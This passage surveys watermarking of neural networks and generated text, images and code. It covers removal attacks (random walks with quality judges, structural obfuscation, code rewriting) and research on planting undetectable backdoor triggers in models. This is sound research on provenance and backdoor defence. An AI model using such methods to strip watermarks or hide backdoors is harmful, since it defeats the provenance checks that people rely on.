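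Christ and colleagues tested this on the language model OPT-6.7B, using passages of about 300 tokens. When an attacker added fresh noise as strong as the mark, the owner still detected more than 80% of the passages for $\varepsilon\ge 0.6$. With noise twice as strong and $\varepsilon=1$, the owner detected roughly half, but another language model scored the text's quality at zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

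No watermark can stop an attacker who knows enough about good text to train an equally good model, so Christ and colleagues prove unremovability only against attackers who know less. The 2001 paper, which they do not cite, makes a similar concession for functions that a buyer can learn from queries.

Their Gaussian assumption also excludes other attackers, including some who could never train such a model. If an architecture normally has no output biases, the original values were all zero, and an attacker can reset them to zero. Someone with an unmarked earlier release can copy its biases if the owner has not changed them since. The proof for detection from text also assumes that attackers change only the biases. The paper argues informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the new model to learn suitable biases.

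### A mark protected by a hard statistical problem

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, objected that some of the assumptions behind the text detector are hard to verify. They wanted to base unremovability on computational hardness instead, as cryptographers do. They also did not use the 2001 paper.

Their scheme also adds noise to the numbers that determine the token probabilities, but it draws new noise for every token of the text. Each noise vector is the sum of a Gaussian part and a small shift. The shift affects only $k$ randomly chosen vocabulary entries and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The owner keeps the Gaussian parts as the key and later averages their values at the tokens that appeared. This average is close to zero for unrelated text and positive for marked text.

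The attacker may see the marked probabilities, and the security argument is that removing the noise would require estimating the hidden shift. With unlimited computing power, about $k\log d$ noise samples are enough to detect the shift, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. If a conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs is true, every efficient algorithm needs about $k^2$ samples. For $d=50{,}000$ and $k=89$, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 960 samples with unlimited computation and 7,900 with an efficient algorithm. A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 samples, which is enough only with unlimited computation.

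The guarantee is narrower than the word "unremovable" suggests. Abdalla and Vershynin prove that any Gaussian distribution an efficient attacker can learn differs substantially from the true distribution of the marked values, but they do not prove that every unmarked text the attacker could produce would be of poor quality. The sampling program adds the noise, which is not stored in the weights, so anyone who has the original weights can skip that step. The scheme therefore suits an owner who reveals the marked probabilities but keeps the unmarked model secret, which is not usually the case with downloadable models.

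### Rewriting a network without changing its function

Many schemes hide a message in particular weights, and the owner reads it by looking at those weights. In 2023 Yan and colleagues showed how to disrupt this at no cost in accuracy. Their *structural obfuscation* adds dummy neurons to the network in three ways:

- some have only zero weights coming in or going out;
- some form groups whose effects on the next layer cancel;
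- some are copies that share the work of an existing neuron, so that an outgoing weight of 0.6 might become two weights of 0.25 and 0.35.

The attacker also shuffles and rescales the neurons. The network still computes the same function, but the owner looks for the message in the wrong places.

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, CANON, that reverses the process. CANON runs the network on a set of test inputs and finds neurons that are active on the same inputs and in constant proportion to each other. It merges these neurons by scaling their outgoing weights and adding them, so that 0.25 and 0.35 become 0.6 again. If the total is close to zero in every layer that uses the group, CANON deletes the group. It then adjusts the later layers to match.

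Jiang and colleagues tested this on nine watermarking schemes and four types of image network, all trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They report a recovery rate of 100% with no loss of accuracy, even when the attacker had combined several kinds of dummy neuron. They counted a recovery as successful if the weights matched the originals apart from their order and scale, or if the mark regained a set share of the similarity it had lost. These results are little evidence of how CANON would perform on language models, because it does not carry its changes through the attention layers those models depend on.

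A true iO would prevent this kind of recovery. Suppose two networks of equal size compute the same function with different weights, and only one contains the owner's message. If an efficient program could restore the original weights after obfuscation, the owner could use it to look for the message and so tell the two obfuscated networks apart. By the definition of iO, no efficient program can do that. Structural obfuscation is much weaker because it makes only simple local changes that leave detectable patterns. For example, the copies of a neuron are always active in proportion to each other.

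A method that put *every* network into a standard form would help the thief. Two networks with the same function would become identical, so any mark that did not affect the function would disappear. If efficient, the method would be an iO for networks, a fast version of the construction that picks the alphabetically first equivalent circuit. Such an efficient method probably does not exist, because it would make P equal NP. It could decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function by comparing their standard forms, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof of the known result that this problem is co-NP-complete. CANON avoids this difficulty because it only has to undo one family of changes.

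### Deciding whether a mark is removable

Wurm also asks how hard it is to decide whether someone could remove a backdoor mark like that of Adi and colleagues. The problem starts with a network, a region $A$ of ordinary inputs described by linear inequalities, some trigger inputs outside $A$, and a maximum size. The task is to decide whether some network within that size agrees with the original everywhere on $A$ but gives a different answer on at least one trigger.

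Wurm shows that the problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the weights of the new network have a reasonable number of digits. Problems at this level have the form "is there an object that passes all of these tests?" Here the object is a replacement network, and there is a test for each input in $A$. A program that checks whether two networks agree can therefore reject one proposed replacement, but that does not show that no replacement exists. Wurm conjectures that the problem is as hard as any at this level, but he has proved only an upper limit on its difficulty.

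For ReLU networks, the problem is easy if the size limit leaves room for one extra neuron per hidden layer, because the answer is then always yes. A trigger $x^*$ outside $A$ violates one of the inequalities that define $A$, say $a\cdot x\le b$. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x-b)$ outputs zero throughout $A$ and a positive number at $x^*$. The attacker can pass this number through the later layers and add a multiple of it to the output, which then changes at $x^*$ but nowhere in $A$. In practice $A$ is harder to describe, since nobody can write the set of ordinary photographs as a short list of inequalities. But a thief who runs a stolen model as a service might still recognize abstract images as unusual queries and refuse to answer them.

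### Triggers that nobody can recognise

The owner would do better with triggers that look like any other input, even to someone who has the code. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied such triggers as a danger, since an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor in someone else's model. They defined a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ with outputs 0 and 1.
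2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, including the full code, and must say which.

The defender therefore only has to judge one particular input, without searching the model for a trigger. If functions of the given type are efficiently learnable from examples, the defender can win by learning the function from random examples, predicting the answer for the input in question, and comparing the prediction with what the program returns. Learnability defeats watermarks in much the same way.

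Christiano and colleagues show that, assuming iO and a puncturable pseudorandom function (PRF), no efficient defender succeeds reliably for polynomial-size circuits in general. Cohen and colleagues used the same tools to hide watermarks. Let $f$ be the obfuscated program for a PRF $F_K$ with one-bit outputs. The backdoored program $f^*$ contains the punctured key $K\{x^*\}$ and returns the wrong bit at $x^*$.

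The defender cannot tell the two cases apart, even when given the trigger, because the obfuscation hides the puncturing, and without the full key the wrong bit looks as random as the right one. A buyer cannot detect a mark in Cohen and colleagues' scheme for much the same reason.

A thief with a model marked this way would be in the same position as the defender and couldn't tell the owner's test query from ordinary ones, even with the complete code. But the proof covers circuits built around a PRF and obfuscated with iO, and nobody has a practical way to do the same for a trained network.

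## Watermarks in generated text and code

The watermark theorems of 2001 concern marks in programs. An *output watermark* is a statistical signal in what a model produces, such as an essay, a picture or a piece of code. The theorems do not apply to essays, because an essay computes no function and so has no behaviour from which an attacker could rebuild an original source. A student who wants to hide an essay's origin only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The student also doesn't need to see the model's code or weights, whereas the attackers in the 2001 theorems start from the marked program's code.

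*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known impossibility result for output watermarks. Boaz Barak is an author of both this paper and the 2001 paper on obfuscation, but *Watermarks in the Sand* does not cite the 2001 paper or mention program obfuscation, and its proof is entirely different.

### How a text watermark works

A typical scheme is KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a keyed function of the preceding tokens divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the sampling program makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens. If a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, its *z-score* is

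$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. An unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones. A text with 144 has a z-score of 6.2, which almost never happens by accident.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the words. Barak (2023) pointed out in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* that weak watermarks are still useful. For example, they can help a company keep its own models' output out of its training data, where there may be no attacker.

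The attacker in the strong definition can query the watermarked model and run weaker models, but has no unmarked model of similar ability. An attacker with such a model could generate a fresh essay without the watermark. The 2001 definition similarly allows for buyers who could have written an equivalent program without the marked copy.

Quality here means how well a response $y$ answers a prompt $x$, measured by a function $Q(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. The attacker's text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. If it did, a model asked for a story might hide its signal in the characters' names, and the attacker could not remove it. If the prompt specifies the names, the attacker can't change them, but the model can't use them for the signal either.

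### The random-walk theorem

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has two tools. A *quality oracle* computes the quality $Q(x,y)$ of any response. A *perturbation oracle* changes a response at random, and with probability at least $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pert}}$ the result is no worse than before. The attack is a random walk over the acceptable responses. It starts from the watermarked response and applies one random change after another, rejecting any that would take the quality below its starting level.

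The walk also has to *mix*, meaning that its position eventually becomes independent of where it began. For this, it must be possible to get from any acceptable response to any other through acceptable responses (*irreducibility*), and the walk must not be locked into a regular cycle (*aperiodicity*). It then approaches a fixed *stationary distribution*. The number of steps needed to come within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}$ of it is at most of order

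$$\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the stationary probability of the least likely response. The number $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 the more slowly the walk forgets its starting point. Thanks to the logarithm, a vast number of possible essays is not in itself an obstacle. With $2^{1000}$ equally likely essays and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}=0.001$, the logarithm is only about 700. If $g=0.99$, the bound is about 70,000 steps, ignoring constants. But if $1-g$ is a billionth, it is 700 billion, and nobody can calculate $g$ for real essays.

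Suppose the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that any particular essay written without the key has at most a 1% chance of being flagged when the key is chosen at random. The attacker's random changes and the stationary distribution don't depend on the key, so once the walk has mixed, its endpoint is like an essay chosen without the key, and the detector flags it at most 1% of the time. Stopping within $0.001$ of the stationary distribution raises this limit to about 1.1%. The endpoints don't have to be equally likely, because the 1% limit applies to each essay.

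The 2001 watermark proofs use the condition on false alarms in a similar way.

In the basic theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about $(1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{pos}})/2$, where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the false-positive rate. The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes mixing only for starting texts of at least median quality. If mixing also holds for all but the worst 5% of texts, the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time against a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The proof relies on assumptions about texts and the attacker's tools, but needs no cryptographic assumption, and the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the owner uses.

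### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles completed by Llama2-7B, a small language model. A weaker model rewrote short passages, and automated checks rejected rewrites that made the text worse. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared each result with the original. The score runs from −1, if GPT-4 always rated the original much better, to +1, if it always rated the altered text much better.

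| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

For a 200-token KGW text, this is a drop from about 144 green tokens to about 112. The final z-scores are all below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The judges were essential because the weaker model could not write good articles by itself. When the weaker model completed 40 articles alone, GPT-4 rated Llama's version much better every time.

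The quality scores are averages over successful attacks only. The researchers also stopped some walks when the z-score fell below 1.645, but an attacker without the key could not have seen that score. The experiment shows that these three watermarks were fragile, but a real attacker would have had more trouble knowing when to stop.

### Texts that small changes cannot connect

Some prompts have only one right answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations and present the solution in a fixed format. A random walk is impossible for these prompts, but Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark is too, since the answer can't be varied to carry a signal. A detector can have few false positives only if there are many good answers and most of them are unmarked.

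A set of good answers can be large without small changes connecting them all. Suppose a model uses its key to choose one of 100 possible theses for an essay, and the detector checks only the thesis. The detector would flag about 1% of essays written without the key. If small changes could never turn one thesis into another without producing nonsense on the way, an attacker who made small changes and rejected nonsense could not remove the mark.

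Zhang and colleagues answer that a perturbation can be any random change, even a large one, and that watermarking schemes usually depend on good answers being connected. They also suggest ignoring good texts that the model would almost never produce. These replies are plausible for marks that depend on word choice, but less convincing for a mark in an essay's thesis, because an attacker who can replace an entire argument without losing quality is close to being able to write the essay.

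### Slow walks and imperfect judges

Amit Sahai, who also co-wrote the 2001 paper, helped test both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took two responses to the same prompt and repeatedly altered one of them, making up to 1,000 changes. They then asked a language model which response the altered text had come from. If the walk had mixed, the text would have kept no trace of its starting point, and the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B failed in 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the correct response in all 53.

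So these walks had not mixed. The watermarks could still have been removed, since an essay can keep its subject and outline after losing most of its green tokens. The removal rates test this more directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues removed the watermark in only 26.1% of cases on average, and in 10.5% once human reviewers had excluded lower-quality texts. Two of their three schemes take the meaning of the preceding text into account, unlike those in the 2023 experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

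The human reviews also showed that the automated judges were unreliable. On 795 altered texts that people had compared with the originals, the best judge reached an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. These errors accumulate over a walk. If one in every 50 changes that a judge accepts is harmful, a walk of 1,000 steps will include about 20 harmful changes.

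Zhang and colleagues had expected real judges to be imperfect and suggested allowing the attacker a small loss of quality. They also expected judges to improve as models improved. The judges in the 2025 test used models that are now well behind the best, so 77% is not a lasting limit.

### Why stronger models may favour the attacker

Zhang and colleagues support this prediction with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good responses, and let $h$ be a hash function, which turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random. The attacker asks for a good response $y$ that also satisfies

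$$h(y)<\frac{2^{256}}{N}.$$

Each good response meets this condition with probability $1/N$, so on average one does. A model that could find that response would have no other to choose from, and so no way to hide a watermark in its choice. The attacker could estimate $N$ by trying different limits, and could try other hash functions if no response qualified.

Models in 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that can run code can evaluate them easily, but it still has to find the right response. If there are $N$ good responses, finding it by trial and error takes about $N$ attempts, which is feasible when $N$ is a million but not when it is the astronomical number of good essays. The thought experiment therefore only offers an intuition about models that can satisfy almost any condition.

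Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) give a more practical reason in *Watermarking in the Sand*, their blog post about the paper. A judge of quality only has to answer yes or no, or give a single number. These answers are too short to hold much of a watermark, so an attacker can use a watermarked model as the judge. Better models are therefore better judges, but they don't obviously make watermarks easier to embed.

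### How much tampering a mark can survive

The random-walk theorem gives no general figure for how much of a text an attacker must change. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives such a limit for schemes that hide a sequence of symbols in the output. If there are $q$ possible symbols, no such scheme can reliably detect its mark after an attacker has changed more than a fraction $1-1/q$ of the symbols in the sequence, which is one half for bits.

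If an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss, about half the bits change and the new sequence contains no information about the old one. A detector that rarely flags random sequences will therefore rarely flag this one. The argument needs no oracles or unproved assumptions, and it applies even if the attacker changes each symbol independently. One half is the exact limit, because Francati and colleagues constructed codes that work at every lower rate of change.

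The theorem does not address the quality of the altered output. The changes needed to remove a watermark from a picture can be invisible. With one image watermark, an ordinary crop and resize changed about half the hidden bits and erased the mark. For text, the limit can be almost meaningless, because it is 99.998% if each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary counts as a symbol.

In practice, a watermark can withstand fewer edits when the model has little choice in what it writes. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, consider a model that writes only "Zero" or "One", each with probability one half. An attacker who changes at most 50 tokens in a 100-token sequence can reach more than half of all possible sequences. Either the detector fails to flag at least one of these, or it flags more than half of all random sequences.

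Mazor and colleagues also built a scheme that comes close to this limit. It survives random substitution of any fixed fraction of tokens below one half, if a constant share of the tokens in a long enough passage are about as unpredictable as a coin toss. Its security depends on a subexponential version of learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that also appears in constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The guarantee covers random substitutions but not the rewriting of whole sentences, so this is a weak watermark.

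### An image watermark that withstood the attack

*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for Infinity, an image generator that produces pictures bit by bit. BitMark makes certain short patterns of bits slightly more common. In marked images, 57.6% of the patterns were of the favoured kind, compared with 49.7% in unmarked images. An attack based on *Watermarks in the Sand* reduced the share to 50.9%, but the detector still found the mark in 89.0% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

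The mark survived because an image contains so many bits. The reported scores imply roughly 340,000 patterns per image, so an excess of 0.9 percentage points is about 3,000 patterns. That is more than ten times the standard deviation if the patterns are independent. The attack also replaced most of the visual details, lowered the quality and took over 12 minutes per image.

This result comes from an experiment with one attack, run for a fixed number of steps. Kerner and colleagues regard it only as evidence that nobody yet has suitable oracles for removing this mark, not as a refutation of the theorem.

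### Marks in the meaning of an output

A watermark that depends on meaning might survive changes that destroy patterns of bits or words. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes such a method, which works with any generator. The owner produces several candidate outputs and uses another model to turn the content of each into a short code. A secret key gives every possible code a score, and the owner uses these scores to choose which candidate to release.

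They prove that the method is *distortion-free*, meaning that, averaged over all keys, the outputs have exactly the same distribution as without the watermark. With any one key, the method favours some codes over others, which makes detection possible. The mark is likely to survive any edit that leaves the representation of the content almost unchanged. But the candidates must differ in content, not just in detail, a requirement that Yossef and colleagues call *semantic entropy*.

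Choosing among $N$ finished outputs also limits the detection rate to at most $N$ times the false-positive rate. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary images, there is at most a 32% chance that it would flag any of 32 candidates. The released image is one of those candidates, so the detector can't recognise more than 32% of marked images. In tests with 32 candidates, the detector recognised 92% of single images, but only at a false-positive rate of 20%. At the same false-positive rate, it recognised every set of ten images, so the method suits collections from one source, such as a social-media account.

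Yossef and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only an output cannot tell which parts the prompt requested, and so risks spoiling the output by changing one of them. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, however, the attacker knows the prompt. Someone who asked for a dog on a beach knows that the model chose the breed and the weather, and is free to change both. Yossef and colleagues' guarantee is therefore for a weak watermark, though it covers a broad class of edits.

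### Generated code

Generated code is both a text and a program. A watermark detector reads its tokens, while an attacker usually has to preserve its function, as in the 2001 paper. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied watermarks that use the preceding few tokens to influence the next one. KGW works this way, and so does SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude.

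Programmers can change a program's tokens without affecting what it does, for instance by renaming variables or adding code that has no effect. *Disappearing Ink* models a series of these changes as a random walk over equivalent programs. If every change is reversible, a step can sometimes leave the program unchanged, and a length limit keeps the number of programs finite, then the result eventually stops depending on which program the walk started from. Each change preserves what the program does, so the attacker doesn't need a separate check on quality.

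However, the walk can reach only some of the correct programs. For example, renaming variables cannot turn one sorting algorithm into another. The proof therefore needs an extra assumption, called *distribution consistency*. It requires the detector to flag the same proportion of programs within each set of mutually reachable programs as among all correct programs. Under this assumption, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate misses about 99% of the rewritten programs. The assumption would fail for a watermark in the choice of algorithm, but it is reasonable for marks in short runs of tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it held in 96.11% of the 1,620 sets they tested.

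They also ran four ordinary obfuscation tools on code from two language models, using three watermarking schemes and two programming languages. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the results after obfuscation were close to that. For each language, at least one tool kept every result below 0.6. The rewritten programs still worked, but some were much harder to read, so a student who submitted one as homework might arouse suspicion anyway.

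Removing a watermark with iO would not require distribution consistency. If the prompt completely determines what the program should do, the argument against exact watermarks still works with any correct program written without the key in place of the unmarked original, provided both programs are padded to the same length. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore flag the obfuscated marked program at most negligibly more than 1% of the time. This holds even for a watermark in the choice of algorithm, which survives renaming and similar changes. Neither iO nor such changes would remove a mark in the program's behaviour, such as its response to an unusual input that the prompt did not mention. The iO argument covers far more watermarks than the tools in *Disappearing Ink*, but nobody can yet run an iO on ordinary software, whereas those tools need little computation and run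 on an ordinary processor.
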